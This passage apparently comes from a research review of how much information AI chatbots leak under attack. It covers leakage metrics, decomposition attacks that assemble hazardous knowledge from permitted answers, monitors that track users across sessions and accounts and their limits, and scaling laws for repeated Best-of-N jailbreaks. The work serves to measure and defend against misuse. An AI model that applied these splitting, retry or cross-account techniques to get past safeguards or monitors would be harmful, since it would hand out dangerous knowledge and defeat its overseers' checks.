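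The correct denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of replies when the truth is yes differs from the distribution when it is no. For this chatbot it is 2.5 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin's proof assumes that the divergence and the mutual information differ by a factor of at most two, but the ratio between them can be arbitrarily large. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) proved in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* that the logarithmic rule holds with divergences in the denominator as the permitted error becomes small, even for testers who choose each question based on earlier replies. They assume that no single reply can completely settle the choice between two hypotheses. This excludes the fully truthful chatbot, for which the divergence is infinite. They also calculated the gain from stopping as soon as one is sure. A reader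 who had to fix the number of questions in advance would need nine to do as well as the 3.7 above.

With many possible secrets, the attacker first has to find a likely candidate and then confirm it. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) extends a result by Burnashev that covers both steps. For K possible secrets, an error probability of ε and the simplest kinds of noise, the number of questions is roughly log₂ K divided by the mutual information, plus log₂(1/ε) divided by the divergence. If the passphrase hints were right 90 percent of the time, a reader who could ask any yes-or-no question would need about 23 to settle on a candidate and about three more to be 99 percent sure of it. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula divides log₂(1/ε) by the mutual information.

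*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on the private data that AI assistants hold in memory, used the formula with 1.5 bits per query as a reference upper bound. The study's 69 percent success rate on the first attempt against GPT-5.4 would imply 1.7 bits by the same formula, which is above that bound.

### When average leakage misranks dangers

A correct figure for mutual information can still misrepresent the danger, because it is an average. Geoffrey Smith showed this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) with two small programs that handle a secret, here a random 128-bit key. The first program prints the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, which is true of one key in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints only the last 17 bits of the key.

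| | Whole key, one time in eight | Last 17 bits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 16.2 bits | 17 bits |
| Chance of naming the key in one guess | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 125 bits | 17 bits |

By mutual information, the second program leaks slightly more than the first, yet it leaves the key safe from guessing, while the first reveals the key to one attacker in eight. Mutual information is an average over many uses, which is useful to an engineer assessing a communication line. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that such an average does not suit the analysis of an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs.

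Smith's alternative starts from the chance that the attacker's best single guess is right, which he calls the vulnerability V. Before any reply, V(X) is the probability of the likeliest secret. Afterwards, V(X|Y) is the chance that the best guess is right given the reply, averaged over the possible replies. Min-entropy leakage is

log₂( V(X|Y) / V(X) ),

so each bit doubles the attacker's chance of success with one guess. The first program raises that chance from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to 1 in 8, which is 125 doublings.

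*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) argues, in reply to Smith, that the ranking of the two programs can reverse under a different distribution of keys. If no key ended in three zeros, the first program would reveal nothing and the second would be more dangerous.

Min-entropy leakage also has a weakness, which Smith acknowledges. It gives the same score to a password check and to a comparison that shows whether a guess is too high or too low. With 4,096 possible passphrases, either kind of reply doubles the chance of a correct guess, from 1 in 4,096 to 2 in 4,096, and so leaks one bit. But an attacker finds the passphrase far sooner with comparisons than with password checks, and mutual information reflects this difference. Mutual information is the better measure for a long search, while min-entropy leakage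 is better when the attacker has only one guess at the secret.

For attackers who get several guesses, *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) points to measures based on guesswork. It also describes g-leakage, a generalisation in which the analyst states how much each outcome is worth to the attacker.

The penalty for a wrong guess also matters. Smith compares his first program with a third that always prints all but the last three bits of the key. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 125 bits. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the third program, since one of the eight must be right. An attacker whose first mistake sets off an alarm might prefer the first, because its output shows whether it has revealed the whole key. A jailbreaker whose account may be suspended is in a similar position to the attacker facing an alarm. A safeguard that fails completely in one conversation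 in a thousand can leak fewer bits on average than one that constantly gives mild hints, yet still be worse if a single complete answer is enough to do harm.

Measures of either kind of leakage should exclude what the attacker could have guessed anyway. Espiritu, Kamara and Moataz (2025), in *Bayesian Leakage Analysis*, criticise cryptographers for reporting only the share of secrets that an attack recovers. They propose comparing that share with what someone with the same background knowledge could recover without using the leak. The same caution applies to hidden instructions, which often contain stock phrases, so a good guess at the usual wording could score well on a similarity test even if the model had leaked nothing.

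### The price of showing reasoning and probabilities

According to MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), Kaneko became interested in the problem when DeepSeek began to show users its model's reasoning. Visible reasoning makes a model more transparent, and developers use token probabilities to diagnose faults in their products, so providers have good reasons to show both.

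Both also help attackers, for much the same reason that the alphabetical hint helps the reader with the passphrase. Two refusals may look identical but have different probabilities behind them, and the difference shows which query came closer to working. Hiding the probabilities does not remove this information entirely. One of Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks estimated them from repeated samples instead, though this took more queries.

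Probabilities can also expose facts about the model itself. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used them to estimate that the internal representation in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has about 4,096 numbers. Cui and colleagues note that some services still supply these probabilities.

How much a provider gains by hiding a signal depends on the attack. Hiding token probabilities would have done little to stop an attack by Cui and colleagues that extracts private data. With the probabilities, the attack recovered the data from GPT-5.4 on the first attempt in 73 percent of cases. Without them, it succeeded in 69 percent, though that figure allows up to 20 guesses at the data. On the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded more often without the probabilities (61 percent) than with them (45 percent).

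The evidence on randomness is mixed in the same way. Providers can make a model's wording more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature. Kaneko and Baldwin found that this reduced leakage and raised the number of queries an attack needed, but also made answers less varied. Cui and colleagues found that their attack worked about equally well at low temperatures.

MBZUAI suggests that providers budget how much information they disclose. If a service leaks I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, an attacker gains at most N · I bits an hour, so a provider that wants to show more can allow fewer queries. This limit holds if I is the most that any query can leak at any stage, but the published estimates are designed to be lower bounds. An attacker can also exceed the limit by using several accounts. MBZUAI adds that the measure doesn't cover a weak moderation filter or leaks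 through response times and caching.

Keeping leakage below one bit per query offers no protection, although Kaneko and Baldwin write that it forces the attacker to make a large number of queries. A yes-or-no label never holds more than one bit, so every service is already at or below that limit. By their own formula, a leak of 0.9 bits per query would let an attacker reach 99 percent reliability in eight queries.

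Their experiments suggest that a provider deciding whether to show reasoning can measure the effect more directly, by running the same adaptive attacks on its own model with the reasoning visible and then hidden, and comparing the number of queries. This requires no estimate of bits, and the result applies to the attacks the provider tried.

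## Harmful knowledge leaked across many answers

The publisher's filter blocks any reply that names a murderer, but a reader can still work out who did it from plot details that the filter lets through. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous knowledge can leak from AI models in the same way. The paper uses the term "inferential adversary" for someone who pieces together the answer to a forbidden question from individually permitted replies. Unlike a jailbreaker, this person doesn't need the model to produce a forbidden reply.

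A tester who counts refusals or jailbreaks may see nothing wrong, since every reply can pass the filter while the total leak grows. The attacker here wants to learn the correct answer to a question about the world, whereas in *Bits Leaked per Query* the attacker wanted to learn a hidden text or whether an attack had worked.

### Measuring what the attacker has learned

Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before asking the model anything, and p₁ the probability afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as

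L = p₁ log₂(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures, in bits, how much the attacker's confidence rose. Alone, it would score a rise from 10 to 90 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent the same, at 3.2 bits, though an attacker at 0.9 percent still has almost no confidence. Multiplying by p₁ changes the scores to 2.9 and 0.03 bits.

Suppose a novel has four suspects and the reader thinks each is equally likely to be the murderer, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The reader knows that everyone but the murderer has an alibi, and asks the chatbot what three of the suspects did on Christmas Eve. The chatbot answers that the doctor dined in Edinburgh, the vicar led the midnight service, and the gardener was in hospital, so the reader can infer that the niece is the murderer.

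| | Probability given to the niece | Remaining uncertainty | Leak so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| After the doctor's alibi | 33% | 1.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| After the vicar's alibi | 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| After the gardener's alibi | 100% | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The three answers are equally innocuous, yet the last one accounts for three quarters of the leak. A monitor that scored each answer as if it were the first would record 0.14 bits for each, which adds up to about a fifth of the true total.

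Unlike mutual information, the measure counts only confidence in the forbidden answer. If misleading answers had convinced the reader that the vicar did it, the reader's uncertainty would still have fallen from 2 bits to zero, but the leak would be zero. Glukhov and colleagues reason that a provider need not worry about an attacker who is confidently wrong.

However, the weighting can oddly give a higher score to an attacker who ends up less certain of the answer. An attacker who goes from 1 to 50 percent confidence scores 2.8 bits, while one who goes from 50 to 100 percent scores only 1 bit.

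### Information censorship and its price

Glukhov and colleagues propose that a provider limit the total leak, and they call this condition information censorship. A safeguard meets it for k questions and a limit ε if no attacker in a stated set can choose k questions that leak more than ε, averaged over the replies the model might give.

Checking every combination of k questions is impossible in practice, so they start from a safeguard that keeps each single reply within ε. They then state that k replies together leak at most

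kε + D,

where D is a correction for replies that depend on one another. D is zero when the correct answer fully determines each reply.

The three alibis are a counterexample to this bound. Suppose the chatbot answers only those three questions, whoever the murderer is. Before asking, the reader gives a one-in-four chance that the doctor has no alibi, which would clear the niece and leak nothing about her. Averaged over both possible answers, one question leaks 0.10 bits, so the bound for three is 0.31 bits. But there is a one-in-four chance that all three have alibis and the reader learns that the niece did it, which leaks 2 bits. The average leak from all three questions is therefore 0.5 bits.

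The last step of the proof is wrong because it adds up terms for the forbidden answers alone, then treats the total as if it covered all answers. The step would be valid for ordinary mutual information. The bound can be repaired in the same way as Kaneko and Baldwin's, by taking ε to be the most that a reply can leak at any stage of the questioning. In the alibi example, a reply leaks at most 0.5 bits, which happens when two suspects remain, so the bound for three questions becomes 1.5 bits, which is correct but loose.

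To show that a safeguard of this kind is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. The model gives its real reply with probability

t = min(ε / L_max, 1),

where L_max is the largest average leak from any one question, and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty string. If empty replies are worthless to honest users, the model's usefulness falls to the fraction t.

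In long conversations, the model can very rarely give a real answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an amateur trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If L_max is 0.5 bits and the provider wants to keep the total leak below 0.1 bits, the model may answer one time in five when an attacker can ask one question, but only one time in 250 when the attacker can ask 50. The second limit is hardly stricter than necessary, because someone who sent the most revealing question 50 times would still have an 18 percent chance of getting at least one real reply.

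A cleverer safeguard could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that none can avoid the trade-off completely. Let U be what an honest user wants to know, V the answer to a forbidden question and Y the model's reply. Then

I(U;Y) ≤ ε + H(U|V) + J,

where H(U|V) is the uncertainty about U that would remain for someone who knew V, and J is what the reply reveals in favour of harmless answers to the forbidden question. The bound leaves plenty of room for a reader who wants to know when the novel came out. A critic who needs the murderer's name for an honest essay can learn no more than ε plus J, since U and V are then the same. Much of biology is useful to students and attackers alike, so a tight limit would affect both.

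### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public dataset meant as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They chose 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity that at least one of two safety filters had flagged. A small attacking model could send six queries to a much larger model behind filters. If the filters caught a query or its reply, the small model received nothing back. The researchers measured the probability that the small model assigned to the right answer before and after the queries.

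The experiment compared a decomposition attack, in which the small model breaks the forbidden question into more innocent ones and combines the answers, with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a jailbreak. On one biology question, the small model at first gave the correct answer a probability of 10 percent. Three permitted answers raised that to 98.5 percent, a leak of 3.3 bits. A successful jailbreak instead raised it to 80 percent, a leak of 2.4 bits.

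The preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives average results for smaller sets of biology and chemistry questions:

| Attacking model | Strategy | Mean leak, biology | Mean leak, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
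| Llama-8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition extracted about twice as much on biology and set off the filters far less often. Its advantage on chemistry with Mistral-7B could be chance (p = 0.32). In the 2025 version, decomposition also kept its advantage against a model the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material, although the training cut that model's own WMDP score from 66 to 37.5 percent.

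The strategy also often failed. Many of the smaller questions lacked the context needed to answer them. The answer to some forbidden questions was a single fact, such as a quantity, that no collection of harmless facts would imply.

### Whose forbidden answer, and whose ignorance

A multiple-choice test has its correct answers marked, but a provider would have to write its own list of forbidden questions and every harmful answer to each, which is hard when the answer is a plan or a program. Even treating WMDP's questions as harmful was debatable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts did not consider them explicitly dangerous, and relied on how the filters classified them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9 percent of WMDP without refusing.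 Most of the knowledge that leaked in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment was therefore probably available to anyone who asked a leading model directly.

How much leaks also depends on what the attacker already knows. A reader who is already 90 percent sure the answer is the niece can gain at most 0.15 bits, while a novice can gain many bits from the same answers. A provider therefore has to decide which attackers to plan for without knowing what any of them believe.

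To account for prior knowledge, Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with a strong, safeguarded model, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that weak models usually got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and several strong models answered identically when they did answer. This left fifty biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of them correctly when asked directly and 18.7 percent under the best jailbreak tested, but the attacker reached 50.6 percent by splitting the questions. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, the best jailbreaks reached 88.7 percent and splitting reached 82 percent. So splitting seems to matter most for the models with the strongest refusals, and a developer that improves only its refusals may push attackers towards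 splitting.

Answering a biology test question correctly is far from building a working weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that testers should measure the advantage a determined user gains over existing documents, search engines and software, and reports a worrying lack of such research. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, came somewhat closer to practice by scoring what the models produced. The projects were a phishing kit and a crude incendiary device, and an attempt succeeded if the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist. Across nine models and 1,080 runs, success averaged 18.7 percent when one message contained the whole project, 26 percent when the project was split over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when it was split over separate sessions. Splitting the project made no meaningful difference for two of the models. Isak and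 Dressman call the 50 percent threshold a convention, and a phishing kit that meets only half the checklist may be useless.

Anthropic assumes that weapons work takes dozens of queries, which supports measuring the total harmful knowledge leaked over a long period. Anthropic also concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. A running total would help much less in those cases, because the harm could be done before the total had grown.

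### Keeping count across accounts and companies

Limiting the total leak requires tracking it across answers. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious queries and judges them together. With one model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.) With another judge it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, and false alarms increased when harmful queries made up a small share of a user's traffic.

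Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, comes closest to keeping a running total of leaked knowledge. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and Magnet records which ones a user has obtained across all sessions. It flags the user once they have obtained a set fraction of the components on any one list. Magnet caught 75 percent of attacks, whereas a detector that judged each session separately caught 45 percent. A tally of components is easier to explain than a number of bits, but Magnet can only detect attacks whose components experts have already listed.

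Both monitors assume that the provider can trace queries to one user. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need that link because it compares each request with similar earlier ones from any user, and reports that it substantially outperformed other defences. However, a later paper, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), points out that a provider's records can be identical whether one person is combining the answers or several honest users each wanted one of them. When they are, no analysis of those records can tell the two cases apart. The paper proves that if attackers can also retry, no monitor restricted to such records can reliably stop them while blocking few honest requests. In its tests, none of ten policies, including TwinGate, stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1 percent of honest requests for the same help.

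Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the records, such as reliable links between identities or a real cost for each new one. Even perfect identity checks at one company would miss answers from another. Each company might stay within its own limit while the attacker, who alone sees all the answers, learns everything. Tracking a shared total would require competitors to pool records of their customers' questions. Isak and Dressman leave the case of several providers to future work.

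### Leakage budgets in use

No AI company appears to have adopted a leakage budget against misuse. Anthropic's 2025 report calls it "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for robustness and sets the largely qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. The company relies on filters that block replies as they are written, along with slower monitoring afterwards. It trades safety against usefulness by adjusting the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that made biology questions send users to a less capable model about 85 percent less often, mainly to stop the safeguards from obstructing harmless questions about health and schoolwork.

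*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a research prototype for privacy with a working budget for leaked information. Here the secret belongs to the user, and the cloud service must not learn it. The prototype counts each answer against this budget in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A limit of 16 nats per answer barely affected the quality of the answers, but it guarantees no protection for a secret code with a million possible values, which contains only 13.8 nats. A limit of 4 nats gives a meaningful guarantee, but the median answer needs 10.

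## Attack success as a function of budget

A success-by-budget curve is easier to produce than a leakage budget, which requires someone to write down every forbidden answer in advance. This is especially true when the budget is a number of tries rather than computation or money, because the tester then needs only a list of harmful requests and a record of how many the attack succeeded on within each number of tries.

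### From one try to many

Suppose a tester has a jailbreak that occasionally works on the publisher's chatbot and tries it repeatedly on each of the 40 novels. For a given novel, every try has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before. The chance that k tries all fail is then (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the novels gives the share still unbroken after k tries,

U(k) = average of (1 − p)^k,

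and the attack success rate is 1 − U(k).

If p is 1 percent for every novel, the unbroken share after k tries is 0.99^k, which shrinks exponentially. The attack has broken about 63 percent of the novels after 100 tries and essentially all of them after 10,000.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which changes the curve a great deal. Suppose p is 2 percent for half the novels and zero for the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 tries now break only 43 percent of the novels, and no number of tries would break more than half. For a given average, any variation in p lowers the success rate at every budget above one try, because the easy requests are broken early and the remaining tries go to the hard ones.

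Researchers often describe smoother variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p), so the average has an exact form:

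U(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

For large k this is close to C · k^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β.

With α = 0.3 and β = 29.7, the average single-try success rate is again 1 percent. But about 38 percent of requests now have a chance below 1 in 1,000, and 19 percent below 1 in 10,000.

| Tries per request | Broken, if all requests are equal | Broken, if p varies as Beta(0.3, 29.7) |
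|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 83% |

An attacker needs 299 tries per request to break 95 percent of the requests in the first case and about 640,000 in the second. A tester who tried each request only once would see no difference between the two cases.

In the second case, the share of requests still unbroken follows a power law. At large budgets, every tenfold increase in tries divides that share by the same factor, here 10^0.3, or about two. By the kth try, nearly all the requests with p well above 1/k have broken, so those left mostly have p around 1/k or less. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests this hard shrinks only as k^(−α). The more tries a request has survived, the harder it is likely to be. A request that has survived 100 tries has on average a 0.23 percent chance of breaking on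 the next, and one that has survived 10,000 has about a 0.003 percent chance.

### Power laws and their exceptions

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, reported a power law of this kind for real models. They sent up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, the attack broke 41 percent of the requests within 100 tries and 78 percent within 10,000. A single plain request had worked 0.6 percent of the time. For many models the results fitted

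−log(S) = a · N^(−b),

where S is the success rate, N the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model.

This looked puzzling, since repeated independent tries on one request should make −log(S) fall exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it using the same data. On individual requests −log(S) did fall exponentially, and the power law appeared only in the average. They also proved that the power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, where requests are almost unbreakable.

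That explained an exception in the original data, where the success rate for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, had risen faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They sampled replies to plain requests and to requests with text added by automated attacks. They then fitted

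−log(S) ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk),

in which ν governs the power law and μ an exponential decay that eventually takes over. In their account, μ is zero if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. It is positive if the attack leaves even the safest request with some minimum chance of breaking. Under attack, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 roughly kept to it.

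The difference matters greatly for a persistent attacker. Suppose an attack on the Beta-distributed requests above gained an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success on every try. After 100 tries, the share of requests still unbroken would be 58 percent instead of 64 percent. After 10,000 tries, it would be less than 0.001 percent instead of 17 percent.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation of the crossover. Any finite list of breakable requests has a hardest one. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that request, and the curve for a single request always decays exponentially. A test on 40 novels would therefore show a crossover even if the publisher's full catalogue had none.

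Biroli attacked five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 requests. On the two models tested at larger budgets, the exponent kept changing as the number of tries grew. On one of them it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. At an exponent of 2, a tenfold increase in tries would cut the share of unbroken requests about a hundredfold. Biroli explains the drift with a log-normal law, in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This gives fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution does.

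A single list of requests can't show whether an exponential ending comes from a real minimum chance of success or from the hardest request on the list. Adding requests can, because the crossover to the exponential would move to larger budgets only if the hardest request caused it. The crossover did move when Biroli compared random subsets of different sizes. This is good evidence that the hardest request explains the ending for that attack, which perturbed each request at random, but Halder and colleagues used added text that automated methods had optimised. Biroli says the model doesn't describe iterative attacks like theirs, so the dispute about them remains open.

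The papers also fit different quantities, so their exponents are not directly comparable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Beta distribution and works with the unbroken share.

| | Quantity fitted | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | −log of the average success rate | Power law |
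| Feng and colleagues | Successes per request, giving the spread of p and the unbroken share | Beta distribution, leading to a power law |
| Halder and colleagues | −log of the average success rate | Power law times an exponential |
| Biroli | Successes per request and per variation, giving the spread of p and the unbroken share | Roughly log-normal, with a drifting exponent |

When the success rate is near 100 percent, −log(S) and the unbroken share are almost equal, but they differ more at lower rates. In the Beta example, they are 0.19 and 0.17 after 10,000 tries, and 1.02 and 0.64 after 100 tries.

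### Predicting larger budgets

Trying 159 requests 10,000 times each takes 1.59 million queries, so testers want to predict success rates at large budgets from results at small ones. Measuring each request's success rate p and putting it into (1 − p)^k doesn't work, because most hard requests have no successes in a small sample. A request that fails on all 100 tries gets an estimated p of zero, although the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 3 percent. In the Beta example, this method would predict that the success rate stays at 36 percent however large the budget, but 1,000 tries would break 66 percent of requests.

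Fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales has different problems. Hughes and colleagues used such a line to predict success at up to 10,000 tries from the first 1,000. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several statistical faults in the method. The points used to fit the line all come from the same tries, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve can also have a different slope from the later part. In the paper's tests, such lines often predicted success rates above 100 percent.

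Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each request, so a request with no successes can still have a small but nonzero p. They also spend more of the attempts on the hardest requests, since these determine the curve at large budgets. Their predictions were closer to the truth than those of earlier methods when checked against records of 10,000 attempts per problem. But 10,000 attempts can't measure success chances much below 1 in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need predictions at far larger scales.

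The method that Feng and colleagues propose for jailbreaks is similar. They try every request n times, estimate α, and scale up the measured result:

U(N) ≈ U(n) · (n/N)^α.

In the Beta example, the unbroken share after 100 tries is 64 percent, and α is 0.3. The formula multiplies that share by 0.1^0.3, or about one half, which leaves 32 percent unbroken and so predicts 68 percent success at 1,000 tries. The exact figure is 66 percent, and Feng and colleagues give a correction that removes most of this error. Extra tries help the attacker more when α is larger, although one passage in their paper has this backwards.

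The method was tested on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, where the judge decides whether a reply counts as a success. The two models were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Using 100 tries on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about 6 points.

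This accuracy is impressive, but half of the true success rates were above 97 percent, which tends to keep errors small when measured in percentage points. Predicting the share of requests that remain unbroken is a harder test. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the method predicted that 0.29 percent would remain unbroken, about ten times the true figure of 0.03 percent. A company that wants to know how well its safeguards resist a persistent attacker needs accurate predictions of this share.

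The Beta distribution does not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied Feng and colleagues' method to a combination of attacks and found that the requests fell into two groups. Some broke on nearly every try, and others broke rarely or, in many cases, not once in 100 tries. A single Beta distribution couldn't represent this, and adding a separate group of unbreakable requests still left a poor fit. The forecast depends heavily on whether such a group exists, but 100 tries can't distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000.

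Biroli's log-normal law did better than the Beta fit when extended from 100 tries to 10,000. Its typical error in the unbroken share was a factor of about 1.2 for each of two models, against 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta fit. But each of the 100 "tries" was a variation of the request for which Biroli had collected 300 replies, so the law was fitted to 30,000 replies per request, more than the 10,000 whose outcome it predicted. The result is useful evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a tester could forecast from a small number of replies.

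### Predicting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how dangerous the worst query will be when a model receives many different ones. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective query.

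They predict that growth using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under the theory, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

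Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works 1 time in 1,000, and the most effective of 1,000 works 1 time in 100. If p is the success rate of the most effective query, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most effective of 10,000 will work about 4.6 percent of the time, and the most effective of 100,000 about 13 percent. Both rates are well above that of any query in the original test.

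Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their versions without safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The lower rate is better because underestimates give developers false confidence.

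Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses replies that give the same help in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku looked for a keyword anywhere in the reply. In that test, the researchers correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time in three out of four cases.

### When attackers adapt

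All these forecasts assume the attacker keeps doing the same thing. Feng and colleagues treat each try as an independent draw with a fixed chance of success, and Kazdan and colleagues state that this excludes attacks that learn from earlier replies. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in the test and in later use come from the same source, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust theirs.

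An adaptive attacker can violate these assumptions completely. A curve fitted to blind guesses at the publisher's passphrase would give a 0.3 percent chance of success within 13 tries, but a reader who has the alphabetical hints is certain to succeed within 13.

Even an attacker who ignores the replies can switch to a better method. Hughes and colleagues found that combining their attack with another known one cut the tries needed to break 74 percent of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. No one could have predicted the combined attack's results from a curve fitted to the first attack. An attacker may also find a universal jailbreak while working on one request, which would then break most other requests in the same domain almost immediately.

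An extrapolated curve therefore estimates only what one attack would achieve with more tries, so a low forecast gives limited reassurance. A high forecast is still a good reason to strengthen a safeguard.

### How the judge and the protocol change the curve

A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries just as real successes do. Suppose the chatbot never reveals a murderer, but the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of its replies as revealing one. If the errors are independent, the measured success rate will be 63 percent after 100 tries and nearly 100 percent after 10,000, the same as for a chatbot that really does reveal a murderer 1 percent of the time. A judge that seems accurate on single replies can therefore be useless for a large budget. To deal with this, Hughes and colleagues had people review every reply that the automated judge had marked as a jailbreak.

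Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much measured success can depend on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the old open-weight model Llama 2-7B and collected 100 replies to each. With a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 100 percent of the requests had at least one success, but this judge had accepted incoherent text. With a language model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was, the rate was 50 percent. An informal check by hand gave about 42 percent, so the stricter judge seems much closer to the truth.

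Repetition alone had a large effect by any of these counts. No judge found a success when the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the same plain requests only once.

The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, ranked first with a success rate of 96 percent when the judge looked for refusal phrases, but last with 2.7 percent under a stricter judge. In 31 of the 50 replies they examined, the model had only translated the request back into English.

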